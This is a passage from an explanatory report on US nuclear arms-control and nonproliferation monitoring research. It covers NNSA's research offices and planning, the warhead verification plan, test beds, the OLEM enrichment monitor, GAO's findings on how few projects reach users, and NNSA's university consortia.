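The committee treated two of these areas as arms-control research: nuclear weapons and material security, and Nuclear Verification. Both also include other work. Their combined share fell from 16.5% to 12.5%. The committee described their budgets as "flat or decreasing" at a time when future arms-control treaties were a focus of policy. That description is slightly too negative for NPAC, whose budget rose in FY2018 and was flat only after that.

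DNN R&D sometimes starts research itself instead of waiting for proposals. In 2015 and 2016 it began putting substantial resources into a small number of large projects, called Ventures, that bring several laboratories together on a long-term problem, often using a test bed. The laboratories suggested some Ventures, and DNN R&D initiated others. Headquarters can therefore use a Venture to choose a problem first and then assign people to it, if qualified people are available. In FY2019 DNN R&D reported that one of its main Ventures, on data analysis for detecting weapons programs, was struggling because the laboratories lacked qualified staff.

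In 2017 DNN R&D also set up a fund of about $10 million a year for risky ideas. The office limits how many proposals each laboratory may submit (five in FY2019 and two in FY2020), depending on how much unallocated money the office has. The fund felt "somewhat like an afterthought" to the committee, which recommended more money and no limit on proposals. A laboratory can also start work with its own discretionary funds. Its managers then make the first decision, and NNSA may take over later.

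Laboratory scientists thus advise on the goals, propose the projects and carry out the work. They also help choose topics for two of the university consortia. From 2010 to 2014 NNSA had a program for anticipating future threats, the Over the Horizon Initiative, but in the years before the review DNN R&D relied heavily on the laboratories to anticipate threats too. Laboratory scientists are a sensible source of advice because they know what an instrument could plausibly measure. But they are also advising on work they hope to do, and they will not negotiate a treaty or carry out its inspections.

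### The 2020 plan for verifying warheads

NPAC's Warhead Verification Program set out its research needs in its 2020 Warhead Verification Capability Development Plan. The program considers each stage of a warhead's life, from deployment on a missile through storage, transport and maintenance to dismantlement. It groups verification methods into three levels, which negotiators could combine as a treaty required.

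At the baseline level, which builds on New START, inspectors confirm that an object is not a nuclear weapon. Under a treaty that limits only the number of warheads, a state gains nothing by declaring a dummy to be a warhead, so inspectors need to check only the objects that the state says are not warheads. They place a neutron detector near the object and confirm that the reading is no higher than natural background. This measurement does not put design secrets at risk.

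At the additional level, inspectors confirm that an object is a warhead and follow it through transport and dismantlement. A treaty that required dismantlement would need these checks, because the requirement could give a state a reason to hand over a dummy and keep the real warhead.

The stretch level adds more detailed measurements, which could support separate limits on different kinds of warhead. It also includes stricter tracking of warheads and stricter checks on the inspection equipment.

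By the time of the 2021 review, the program had funded the baseline level and some techniques from the additional level, but it had not started significant work on the stretch level. Its budget was $5 million a year, less than 1% of the NNSA total in the table. DNN R&D could have started the longer-term research, but it was doing little on warheads either. A campaign to record the radiation from American warheads ended in FY2018, and afterwards the office had only one warhead verification project. It held a meeting in December 2020 to decide what to fund next, and the stretch level was one possibility.

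With so little money, it made sense to begin with the methods that a treaty could use soonest. The committee accepted this but warned that the stretch research might take many years, and that if NNSA kept postponing it, the methods would not exist when negotiators needed them. Something similar happened in 1963, when seismologists found their best way of identifying explosions just too late for the test-ban talks. The committee recommended, and repeated in its final report, that work on all three levels proceed in parallel whenever possible. That would require either raising the budget above $5 million a year or doing less baseline work.

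### Who reviewed the system?

Congress ordered the National Academies review in the defense authorization act for FY2020 and directed NNSA to sponsor it. The Department of Energy, whose programs the review would assess, paid for it under a contract. The Academies are a private institution that advises the government on science, and they had outside experts review the drafts.

Congress wanted results in time for the FY2022 budget. Because of the pandemic, the committee collected its evidence by video in two months and drafted an interim report in one more. The committee could not assess the intelligence agencies for that report, which came out in April 2021. In a second phase, members received classified briefings and visited research and operational sites. They completed the final report in June 2022, and settling its classification markings took until January 2023.

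The final report is restricted, but the Academies published a summary with the same title, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (National Academies, 2023). According to the summary, the additional evidence confirmed the interim findings, and the committee kept all 16 of its earlier recommendations. Outsiders cannot check the classified part of that evidence.

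The committee knew the system well and had ties to it. Jill Hruby, who chaired the first phase, was a retired director of Sandia, one of the laboratories that receive the research money. According to the National Academies, six of the 13 original members worked at a national laboratory or had retired from one. After changes in membership, six of the 10 members fit that description.

Hruby left the committee in May 2021 and became the head of NNSA. The vice chair, Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group, left that August and became NNSA's deputy administrator for nonproliferation, in charge of both DNN R&D and NPAC. Sallie Ann Keller of the University of Virginia chaired the second phase, in which the committee was assessing an agency whose new leaders had helped write the interim recommendations.

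These connections are some reason to discount the committee's calls for more money and a higher priority, since people who have spent their careers in the field are likely to favor both. The same connections make its criticism of the field more credible. In 2023 it called the research community, which includes its members' own laboratories, "insular" and said the community should take more ideas from outside. The committee's findings about planning have less to do with the laboratories' interests, because they mainly concern the White House and the agencies.

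### Did the agencies know what was needed?

Leaders of DNN R&D and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency told the committee that needs and priorities were "very well understood" among the agencies. Officials from several agencies said that routine contacts kept everyone informed. The State Department disagreed, saying that its needs document was ineffective and that the government lacked regular senior-level coordination of this research.

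Both accounts could be accurate. DNN R&D may have understood what the State Department wanted but given it a low priority, which would fit its record on arms-control proposals. An office with its own money is also more likely to be satisfied with informal contacts than one that has to persuade others to spend theirs. But the committee had another reason to doubt that the needs were well understood. The agencies that briefed it did not give a common account of the near-term or long-term gaps in American capabilities.

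In its interim report the committee judged coordination "somewhat effective," but said it relied heavily on informal dealings and personal relationships, "making it fragile and transient." Such arrangements can work well while the same people stay in their jobs, but NNSA expected in its planning documents that 40% of the Energy Department and NNSA workforce would be eligible to retire by 2023.

The committee also found no regular process for working out what the whole research community would need in 10 to 20 years, though individual agencies did some of this. The Air Force center had its roadmap, and the National Counterproliferation Center, an intelligence body, had analyzed threats to 2035 and beyond. The counterproliferation center had also begun comparing current research with expected needs, but its last study of this kind was more than ten years old. One DNN R&D official said it is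 hard to plan a decade ahead with the other agencies because they concentrate on current operations.

This matters more for early-stage research than for equipment purchases. Control of Congress and the White House may change several times before a new detector is ready, and a six-year planning document covers only part of its development.

The committee wanted the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, to run a permanent planning process across the agencies. It also proposed an outside advisory board that would look at least 10 to 20 years ahead. Its final report added the White House science office as a joint leader of the planning process. By then the committee had examined more of the existing arrangements, and the National Academies summary calls them "insufficient, incomplete, or unproven" for identifying longer-term needs.

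A formal process might not settle disagreements about money. NNSA and the Defense Department have a long-standing written agreement on the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and NNSA has made those sensors a top priority. Yet in 2023 the National Academies committee found that the two departments' differing priorities had caused serious problems in running the system. The Pentagon's inspector general had described the problems in 2018, and the committee found that progress since then had been insufficient. It concluded that any solution would have to coordinate budgets as well as requirements.

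### What happened after the 2014 warning?

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, had already called for a formal planning process in *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014). It stressed addressing "the problem 'whole'" instead of leaving each agency to handle its own part. It also wanted a national testing capability where developers and users could try out monitoring methods together, with a standing team that would try to defeat those methods.

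The government took several steps to improve planning over the next five years. In August 2015, a presidential directive on detecting nuclear proliferation set up new coordination measures, but the State Department told the National Academies committee in 2020 that these were not enough.

Congress then required the president to produce a plan for verification and monitoring, including costs and funding needs over ten years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) that the administration's plan met most of the requirements but left out future costs and funding needs. Because the plan lacked those figures, an agency could endorse it without committing to pay for any of it.

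In December 2019 a White House subcommittee issued a strategic plan for nuclear defense research covering FY2020 to FY2024. Its previous plan, from 2012, covered the years only to 2017. The 2008 and 2012 plans included timelines, measures of success and current funding for each topic, but the 2019 plan had none of these. The subcommittee also did not rank its research priorities or identify which ones agencies were already working on. White House officials described the drafting as a consensus-building exercise. That may explain the lack of ranking, since any ranking would have put some agencies' work below others'.

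NNSA made more progress on testing and expertise. It opened several test beds after 2014, although two of the best known date from 2009 and 2010. In FY2020 it created the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program. The National Academies committee praised the test beds and the program, and recommended expanding both where appropriate. The program's budget began at $22.5 million and had grown about sevenfold by FY2026.

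The planning recommendation had drawn a weaker response as of January 2023. According to the National Academies summary, the committee found that coordination mechanisms still fell short of what it had recommended two years earlier, although attention and funding for arms-control monitoring had recently increased. The committee had also asked for a warhead verification test bed that universities, companies and foreign experts could use, and NPAC's refurbishment of the facility at Pantex should provide part of it.

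## What do the national laboratories do with the money, and how much reaches inspectors?

The national laboratories use NNSA's money to run research projects and to maintain the staff, nuclear facilities and test sites the projects need. Most projects make technical progress, but few produce anything that inspectors use. In 2017 GAO examined 91 projects and found that 33 had passed a technology on to a user, and that 17 of those had led to something in active use. Only four of the 17 came from NPAC, which works more closely with inspectors than DNN R&D does.

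### What standing funding buys

A physicist with a three-year grant can build a neutron detector and try it on a small sealed source. To learn whether it would work on a warhead, the physicist also needs kilograms of plutonium, a guarded building to store it, and colleagues cleared to see the results. An ordinary grant would not cover these, and getting a security clearance can take many months.

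The laboratories already have all of this, mainly because the weapons program needs it too. NNSA's nonproliferation offices pay for projects that use these resources and for equipment that outlasts any one project. DNN R&D has $83.9 million for major equipment in FY2026, about a tenth of its budget, according to the Department of Energy.

This arrangement keeps most of the money in a few laboratories. GAO's *Nonproliferation R&D* (2002) found that NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, had received nearly 75% of the research program's $1.2 billion over five years. The National Academies committee reported in 2021 that DNN R&D worked with industry only through small-business programs that Congress requires, which made up less than 4% of its research spending.

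Relying on the same few institutions can narrow the range of ideas. DNN R&D ran a prize competition for algorithms for a difficult radiation-detection problem. It first invited scientists at government laboratories, and most of their entries used traditional physics-based methods. When it opened the competition to the public, almost all the entries used machine learning or other data-science techniques. The committee did not report which group's algorithms worked better.

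### Three test beds

A test bed gives researchers something realistic to measure and a record of what happened, so that they can check their conclusions. By early 2021, NNSA had told the National Academies committee about eight test beds, one of them still in development. Together they covered uranium handling, plutonium processing, weapon manufacture, underground explosions and remote reactor monitoring.

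Other agencies can use the test beds for free. Before a series of experiments, the participants spend months agreeing on a plan. They can then try their instruments on the same event and see which ones work. NPAC has also used a test bed to train inspection teams.

The Source Physics Experiments in Nevada measure how underground explosions produce seismic waves, particularly shear waves, which move the ground at right angles to their direction of travel. A symmetrical explosion in uniform rock would produce no shear waves, whereas earthquakes produce strong ones, so analysts can tell the two apart by comparing the strength of different wave types. But real explosions produce some shear waves, and analysts need to know how strong these will be for a small explosion in unfamiliar rock.

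According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?*, the laboratories set off six chemical explosions in granite between 2010 and 2016. They set off four more in dry alluvium, a soft sediment, in 2018 and 2019. Some of the experiments used as many as 1,500 sensors, Sandia reported.

The researchers varied the size and depth of the explosions but recorded those at each site on the same network of stations. This let them separate the effects of the explosion from the effects of the ground the waves had crossed. At a given frequency, the strength R of a recorded signal is roughly

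R = S × G

where S is the strength of the waves leaving the source and G is the effect of the ground between the source and the station. Two explosions in the same hole have nearly the same G at any one station. Dividing one record by the other therefore cancels it:

R₁ / R₂ = S₁ / S₂

*Insights From the Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions* explains that the ratio isolates what happened near the source. Researchers can then compare granite with alluvium, and both with records of old nuclear tests at the same site. For a third phase, they chose Rock Valley, also in Nevada, to compare explosions directly with earthquakes, according to Pyle, Chen and colleagues in *Rock Valley Direct Comparison Relocation Working Group Location Results and Recommendations*. Another agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also used the site, paying for surface explosions above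 the alluvium hole.

The Nevada National Security Site's *Scientists can better detect underground nuclear explosions* says the experiments "greatly advanced" American detection abilities. The site helped run them, so this is not an independent assessment. In 2021 the National Academies committee still listed better yield estimates for unfamiliar test sites among the needs research had not met. American analysts had the same difficulty estimating the yields of Soviet tests in the 1970s.

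In the Oak Ridge project, Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios (MINOS), researchers have studied the signatures of fuel reprocessing since 2017. Reprocessing separates plutonium or other useful material from used reactor fuel. A signature is any measurable trace of an activity that someone might detect from outside. The researchers collect signatures from the laboratory's High Flux Isotope Reactor and a nearby center that processes radioactive material.

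Both facilities operate for other purposes, so MINOS gets realistic data without the expense of building a plant to observe. The researchers can also ask the operators what the facilities were actually doing, which they could not do with a foreign plant. But a research reactor and a radiochemistry center are imperfect substitutes for a weapons program's production line, so a method that works at Oak Ridge may need more testing before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

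NPAC uses the Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility, which is meant for warheads, to prepare for future treaties by testing and demonstrating monitoring equipment and running exercises in using it. The facility is at a working weapons plant, so developers can find out early whether an instrument meets the plant's safety and security rules. Outsiders will probably learn less from it than from the Nevada explosions, because warhead designs are secret.

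### The Nonproliferation Stewardship Program

The United States no longer carries out many of the nuclear activities it wants to detect abroad. It shut down its last plutonium production reactors in 1987, according to the National Academies. Its last two uranium enrichment plants closed in 2001 and 2013, leaving the country with no American-owned enrichment plant. The people who ran these facilities are retiring, and most of their successors have worked only at laboratory scale.

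Much of what the retiring staff know is not written down. An experienced operator may be able to tell from a purchase order or an odd pattern of deliveries that someone is preparing to enrich uranium, which a scientist who knows the process only from textbooks may miss. In September 2020 DNN R&D told the committee that the country risked losing the skills it needs to recognize the early signs of a weapons program.

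NNSA's response is the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, whose budget grew from $22.5 million in FY2020 to $60 million in FY2021 and $162 million in FY2026. Much of the work is building small versions of the lost processes for staff to operate. The FY2027 plans include equipment for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, a test bed for making uranium components, and several plutonium laboratories. The $12.4 million increase requested for that year would help upgrade a classified computer at Oak Ridge that models gas centrifuge enrichment.

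In June 2026 NNSA broke ground at Oak Ridge on the Advanced Testbed and Operations Learning Laboratory, where staff will gain experience with enrichment technology. At the ceremony the head of NNSA, Brandon Williams, said, "It takes a weapons program to know a weapons program." Exchange Monitor's *NNSA breaks ground on new Oak Ridge nonproliferation facility* reports a cost of $33.8 million and an expected completion date of summer 2028.

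Williams was talking about assessing foreign weapons programs, which is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. But inspectors would need similar expertise under a treaty that limited the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and negotiators would need it to judge which limits they could monitor. The program's results are harder to demonstrate than an instrument's, because it succeeds by preserving skills that people would otherwise have lost. DNN R&D has promised the Secretary of Energy an annual report on whether the laboratories can still support nonproliferation work. The committee wanted this assessment to look at least ten years ahead.

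### Who pays to finish an instrument?

DNN R&D's proliferation-detection office rarely pays for work beyond TRL 4, the stage at which a team tests the parts together in a laboratory. No formal rule sets this limit, but DNN R&D and NPAC told the National Academies committee that the members of Congress who control appropriations expect the agencies that need the equipment to fund its final development.

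Many projects end between technology readiness levels (TRL) 4 and 7, a range developers call the "valley of death." At this stage, an instrument that works on a laboratory bench must also survive vibration, heat and humidity, comply with any treaty restrictions on equipment, and produce a result in the time inspectors have. Safety procedures can make trials at a working nuclear facility prohibitively expensive.

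Developing satellite sensors all the way to working equipment took up about 29.5% of DNN R&D's budget in FY2020. NNSA officials told GAO that about 90% of earlier spending on the sensors had gone to production and the rest to research.

A project is more likely to get through this stage if a future user argues for it and helps find the money. DNN R&D can work with the Air Force Technical Applications Center for years and still have no one to take over the result if the Defense Department does not budget for the final development.

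NPAC's verification office can develop equipment for treaty inspectors some way past the laboratory stage, but another organization then has to prepare it for inspections and show both sides that they can trust it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency used to do part of this work. From about 2016 it shifted its research toward helping military commands counter weapons of mass destruction, and in 2021 the committee could not identify a clear successor. The committee recommended that the Defense Department appoint an organization to set requirements for NNSA's arms-control technology.

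### How the IAEA got its enrichment monitor

New technology reaches IAEA inspectors more easily. NPAC's Office of International Safeguards takes promising prototypes, pays to develop them until the IAEA can accept them, and hands them over. The National Academies committee considered this more successful than the arrangements for arms control or test monitoring. The on-line enrichment monitor (OLEM) is one example.

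Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant raises this share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Most power reactors need less than 5% and weapons need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Inspectors therefore want to know the enrichment level of the gas in the pipes. They used to rely on samples and could wait up to three weeks for the results, according to NNSA's *OLEM* (2016).

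OLEM sits on the outside of a pipe and measures continuously. It counts gamma rays of a particular energy that uranium-235 emits. The count depends on the enrichment level and also on how much gas is in the pipe, so OLEM measures the pressure and temperature to work out the density. If C is the count rate, E the enrichment, P the pressure and T the absolute temperature, then approximately

C = k × E × P / T

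and therefore

E = C × T / (k × P)

where k is a constant that depends on the detector and the pipe, and that technicians find by calibration. A small computer in the device does the calculation and sends the result to the IAEA over an encrypted network.

In December 1997 Los Alamos installed an earlier monitor of this kind at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, and IAEA inspectors used it until the following October, according to *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. NNSA traces OLEM to an agreement under which Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium while the United States monitored the process, so work for an agreement between two rivals helped produce an instrument for international safeguards.

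In June 2006 the IAEA set goals for safeguards at centrifuge plants, including the prompt detection of undeclared production, according to *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*. In 2012, *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a Los Alamos report on a related device, said that "substantial work" still remained before the prototype could become a production instrument.

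Staff from the laboratories helped the IAEA do that work for OLEM. James Ely, a physicist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), joined the IAEA in 2013 for three years. There he led the team that turned Oak Ridge's prototype into a small production run, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). The United States had no enrichment plant of its own, so the developers tested the technology at plants in New Mexico and the Netherlands owned by URENCO, a European company.

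The IAEA installed OLEM at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2016. GAO reported the following February that inspectors were using it to confirm that Iran was enriching uranium to no more than 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Nearly ten years had passed since the IAEA described its needs, even though the agency was a permanent customer and an NNSA office was paying for the middle stage.

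Field use then revealed that uranium gradually builds up inside the pipe and emits the same gamma rays as the gas. If the gas is enriched to exactly 3.67% and the deposits add 10% to the count, an uncorrected reading would be 4.04%. A plant obeying the limit would then appear to be breaking it, much as legal Soviet tests once appeared to break theirs.

Analysts can estimate the effect of the deposits and subtract it, but this takes time and makes the result less certain. PNNL has built a successor that measures the gas and the deposits separately. In January 2026 the laboratory was planning to test it at an IAEA-affiliated center in Britain for several months, long enough for deposits to form.

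### What GAO found in 2017

GAO drew its 91 projects from a list of 511 that had cost NNSA more than $1.1 billion from FY2012 to FY2015. It chose mainly from the best-funded quarter of the projects and from five large laboratories, so the results may not apply to the other projects. It counted a technology as transitioned if a user outside the project team had received it, and as deployed if a federal agency or foreign partner was actively using it.

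| Research area | Projects examined | Transitioned | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation detection, including forensics (DNN R&D) | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Proliferation detection (DNN R&D) | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Safeguards (NPAC) | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear verification (NPAC) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 91 | 33 | 17 |

Nuclear detonation detection accounts for more than half of both totals. Its users include the operators of permanent monitoring networks. The Defense Department supplies detailed requirements and delivery dates for satellite sensors. In the other three areas, which are closer to what inspectors do, users received technologies from 15 of 68 projects (22%) and were using those from eight (12%).

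Five of 17 safeguards projects reached a user, a lower share than the OLEM story might suggest and almost the same as for nuclear verification, where three of 11 did. There are too few projects to tell whether the IAEA route works better, but it does not guarantee success. The one nuclear verification project in use had produced a counter for nuclear fuel.

The count of 17 is also somewhat generous because GAO included scientific knowledge as well as equipment. For example, it counted research on the waves from underground explosions because the Air Force and international scientists use the findings to locate tests and estimate their size. But NNSA may not know about some classified uses, so a count based on its information could miss them.

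All but three of the 91 projects had advanced a technology or the science behind it. That left 55 that had made progress without passing anything on. GAO did not say how many stopped for each reason, but it gave examples:

- Oak Ridge had built a camera for gamma rays, but it was still a laboratory prototype.
- Livermore had a hand-held neutron generator that no user had asked for.
- An NPAC project had developed a way of imaging warheads with fast neutrons, but no agreement required warhead inspections. NNSA was using the imager at its own sites to collect reference data on weapons.

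Another 16 projects had delivered a technology that GAO did not count as deployed. In 13 of these, the user still had work to do before deploying it. For example, one military user had received an instrument at a low readiness level and needed to find money to finish it, and another was still evaluating software. GAO could not confirm whether anyone was using the technologies from the other three.

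### Is a low rate a failure?

GAO cautioned that a higher deployment rate does not prove a research program is better. Much of the work is too basic to lead directly to a product, and some of it prepares for needs that may never arise. If NNSA funded only instruments that inspectors could use immediately, it would have little to offer when negotiators reached an agreement on warheads. Funding the neutron imager is a reasonable way to prepare for such an agreement.

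The argument from readiness does not cover the neutron generator, which had no customer, or the military instrument, whose customer lacked the money to complete it, because neither was waiting for a treaty. Even for future agreements, a prototype at TRL 4 is only partial preparation, because negotiators would still have to wait years for an instrument that inspectors could use. The argument is much stronger if somebody pays to develop the most promising prototypes further before a treaty exists.

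Technical risk can't explain most of the gap either. DNN R&D expects 20% of its projects to miss their readiness targets, but 94% of its early proliferation-detection projects met them in FY2019. In nuclear weapons and material security, the area closest to warhead inspections, all of these projects met their targets. The National Academies committee praised these results but suspected that the office was choosing too few risky projects. If nearly every project meets its target and few of the results enter use, the targets are probably set well below what users need.

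The committee nevertheless wrote in 2021 that it "did not see evidence of waste or inefficiency" in the research programs. It thought money was their main constraint, and listed several needs they could not fully meet, including trusted ways to confirm warheads and to distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles. The committee's view is useful because its members knew the technology, but they did not audit the programs, and they relied heavily on briefings from the organizations that fund and do the work.

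DNN R&D did not consistently record what became of its projects when GAO reviewed it, so an audit would have been difficult. Its public performance measures reported percentages of progress toward goals that were mostly classified or restricted, so outsiders could not tell whether the goals were the right ones.

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for FY2018 by requiring NNSA to track the results of its non-basic research. By February 2018, DNN R&D had reviewed 441 projects and introduced a closing report for each new project. GAO marked both of its own recommendations as implemented. NNSA can now count how many projects reach a user, but it would need a separate assessment to know which of the others could be ready in time for a treaty.

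## How do the university consortia work, and what have they produced?

NNSA funds each university consortium for five years at a time, and students do part of their training at the national laboratories. By early 2021 the consortia had placed more than 140 people in laboratory jobs, but nobody has worked out how many would have taken those jobs without the consortia. The University of Michigan led a verification consortium from 2014. NNSA did not renew it in 2024, and no consortium with the same purpose has replaced it.

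### What the 2009 law changed

Congress created the program in its appropriations act for 2009. The act gave $15 million a year each to NNSA, the rest of the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to spend at universities. Each agency had to support research relevant to its own work, and together they had to sustain nuclear science and engineering as an academic field. According to the National Academies, Congress renewed the arrangement for 2021 at the same level. NNSA's $15 million is enough for three of the four current consortia.

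DNN R&D used to fund university research through broad agency announcements, in which an agency lists the subjects that interest it and researchers propose their own projects. A professor with an idea for a detector could apply alone, but now has to belong to a consortium that wins an award. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) advises students who want to take part to contact a professor who is already a member.

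Consortia fund universities for longer, about the length of a doctorate, so a professor can take on a student without having to find new money halfway through. The National Academies committee that reviewed NNSA's programs in 2021 thought this stability helped long-term research. But it worried that the consortia concentrated money in a few universities that often worked together already, and that the emphasis on students left the professors' own expertise underused.

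The committee also had doubts about how DNN R&D chose the consortia's subjects. For the more specialized consortia, the office consulted the laboratories but not academics. In a field like data science, an important method may appear a year after NNSA has written the call for applications, so the committee wanted consortia to be free to change direction. It did not conclude that the older system was better and left the comparison for others to study.

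### How NNSA chooses a consortium

NNSA's *Nuclear Science and Engineering Consortium for Nonproliferation* (2025) sets out the current rules. This call for applications, which apparently led to the latest award to the University of California, Berkeley, offers up to $25 million over five years to a single consortium. Only American universities that grant doctorates may apply, and the lead university must bring in at least three others and at least one national laboratory. An existing consortium can apply for another five years, but it competes with all other applicants and should assume that the reviewers will not see its earlier application.

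NNSA releases the money for a five-year award one year at a time, provided that Congress has appropriated it and the consortium has made substantial progress. The award is a cooperative agreement, so the agency takes part in running the project. NNSA staff help set milestones and judge whether the consortium has met them, and NNSA may ask the national laboratories to test what the universities deliver. Consortium members also present their work at an annual University Program Review.

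All the consortia's work must be unclassified, so students can publish their results and foreign experts can examine an instrument's design. But university researchers cannot use classified measurements of real warheads, which means a laboratory has to take over before anyone can fully test the instrument.

Fellowships and scholarships go only to U.S. citizens and permanent residents, because the jobs NNSA has in mind require a security clearance. A consortium needs written permission to pay anyone else. The restriction makes sense for recruiting laboratory staff but is a drawback for research, since many graduate students in American engineering departments come from abroad.

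### The laboratory stay

Every consortium-funded student must spend at least one summer at a national laboratory, according to ORNL. Students may do their doctoral research there, learn a skill such as data science, or explore a related field such as policy. Under the 2025 call, postdoctoral researchers are also expected to spend time at a partner laboratory, and some professors to accompany their students for four to eight weeks.

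The consortium pays for the student's stay through the home university, but it may not pay the laboratory anything. Laboratory scientists' existing projects pay for most of the time they spend supervising students. When the committee reviewed the program, NNSA was giving the laboratories a total of about $1 million a year, which covered administration but not mentoring or research.

DNN R&D gave the committee three reasons for barring consortia from paying laboratories. Congress had intended the grants for universities. The students were supposed to join research that the laboratories were already doing with DNN R&D money. Sending money to a laboratory through a university would also add prohibitive overhead costs.

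These are good reasons to keep laboratory costs out of the university award, but they are not reasons against the committee's recommendation that NNSA pay mentors directly. Under the 2025 call, the laboratories are still expected to cover mentoring from their existing DNN R&D funds, so a scientist whose project has little money to spare has a reason to turn a student away.

The rule also makes the consortia look cheaper than they are. By 2021, close to 200 laboratory scientists had helped with mentoring and summer programs in the Berkeley consortium alone, according to *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts* (Vujic and Goldblum, 2021). The consortium's budget does not include the cost of their time.

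### Eleven awards since 2011

NNSA has made eleven consortium awards of up to $25 million each, or $275 million if Congress funds all of them in full.

| Year of award | Lead university | Consortium | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 2016, 2021, 2025 | California, Berkeley | Nuclear Science and Security Consortium | Nuclear science and engineering in general |
| 2014 | Michigan | Consortium for Verification Technology (CVT) | Treaty verification, safeguards, secret nuclear activities |
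| 2014 | North Carolina State | Consortium for Nonproliferation Enabling Capabilities | Signatures of nuclear material, simulation, data science |
| 2019 | Michigan | Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification (MTV) | Nuclear physics, secret production, nuclear explosions |
| 2019, 2024 | Georgia Tech | Consortium for Enabling Technologies and Innovation | Data science, advanced manufacturing, new instruments |
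| 2023 | Florida | Consortium for Nuclear Forensics | Identifying and tracing nuclear material |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Enabling Capabilities in Technology Consortium | Environmental science, radiochemistry, reactors |

The Berkeley consortium is the oldest and the broadest. Its first purpose was to recruit and train students in the nuclear sciences, whereas DNN R&D told the two consortia it added in 2014 to work on specific topics. The group had 11 universities when NNSA (2021) announced Berkeley's third award and nine when NNSA (2025) announced the fourth.

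The table lists the two lead universities as given by the National Academies, the University of Michigan and the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. A copy of NNSA's press notice about the 2019 awards switches them, listing Michigan as the lead of the Georgia Tech consortium.

The forensics consortium has 16 universities, including Michigan and Berkeley, according to NNSA (2023). Its award ends in 2028 at the latest, and NNSA has invited applications for the next award, which were due on June 10, 2026, according to the contract-listing service Sweetspot (2026).

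The university that leads a consortium usually leads the next one too. Seven awards had reached the end of their term by the end of 2025, and the same university led the next consortium after five of them. The exceptions were North Carolina State in 2019 and Michigan in 2024. This pattern supports the committee's concern about a closed circle, although experience of running a consortium is a fair reason to choose a group.

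### The Consortium for Verification Technology

NNSA invited applications for a verification consortium in May 2013 and announced the award to Michigan on March 31, 2014. The consortium would work on arms-control verification technology, including safeguards, according to the announcement, which the Los Alamos Daily Post reproduced in *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant to Improve Nuclear Arms Control*. The consortium would also model how seismic waves travel, to help detect underground tests.

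CVT brought together 13 universities:

- Michigan, the lead
- Columbia, Duke, MIT, Princeton and Yale
- Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, North Carolina State, Oregon State, Penn State and Wisconsin

Nine national laboratories took part, including the three weapons laboratories and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which normally works on fusion energy (Tabirian, 2015, *Universities, Labs Collaborate on Nonproliferation Tech, Talent Recruitment*).

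Sara Pozzi, a professor of nuclear engineering at Michigan, directed CVT. In November 2015 she described its main technical problems to the American Nuclear Society. Researchers needed ways to find secret production of plutonium or enriched uranium, to detect small explosions anywhere on Earth, and to verify that a state had dismantled a warhead without revealing secret information to inspectors. CVT supported several projects on verifying warhead dismantlement.

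Laboratory scientists also visited the universities for up to two weeks at a time. *Sandia National Laboratories' Consortium for Verification Technology Fellowship Report* (2017) describes one visit, in which a Sandia scientist spent eight days in Michigan's nuclear engineering department. The scientist toured laboratories, met students and professors, and gave six 90-minute lectures, which made up half of a short course on risk analysis in nuclear arms control. Few nuclear engineering departments would have anyone on staff to teach that subject.

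In its five years, CVT recruited and trained more than 290 students, according to the University of Michigan. More than 40 people with doctorates or postdoctoral posts went on to jobs in national laboratories, industry, government and universities, but that figure does not show how many joined the laboratories. The university credits CVT with new detectors and methods for verifying treaties, but its summary does not include a count of publications or identify who uses the methods.

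### Did verification lose its consortium?

CVT's funding ended in 2019, but NNSA gave it until 2020 to spend the remaining money. MTV followed under the same director, with 14 universities and 13 laboratories. At least eight of CVT's 13 universities joined MTV.

The new consortium had less to do with treaties. Casleton and Perfetti (2021), in *Introduction to the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification (MTV)*, list its three main research areas as basic nuclear and particle physics, signals from nuclear activities, and the monitoring of nuclear explosions. Policy was a supporting subject. The University of Michigan gave an example of the work in each area:

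- Antineutrinos are particles that reactors emit and that pass straight through the Earth. A large underground detector might use them to show from far away whether a reactor is running, and its operating schedule can indicate whether it is making plutonium for weapons.
- Plants and animals near a nuclear site may take up traces of the materials it releases. Researchers looked for changes that would reveal uranium enrichment or plutonium separation.
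- Explosions produce sound too low for people to hear. An app could turn ordinary smartphones into a network for recording it.

An inspector could use some of this research under a treaty, but most of it would also help an intelligence agency without access to the site. None of the three examples involves examining a warhead.

MTV's five years were due to end in 2024. In November 2023, NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research & Development University Program* (2023) invited existing and new consortia to apply for the next round. According to HigherGov's *DNN Research and Development University Program* (2023), NNSA expected to make two awards, which would match the number in 2019.

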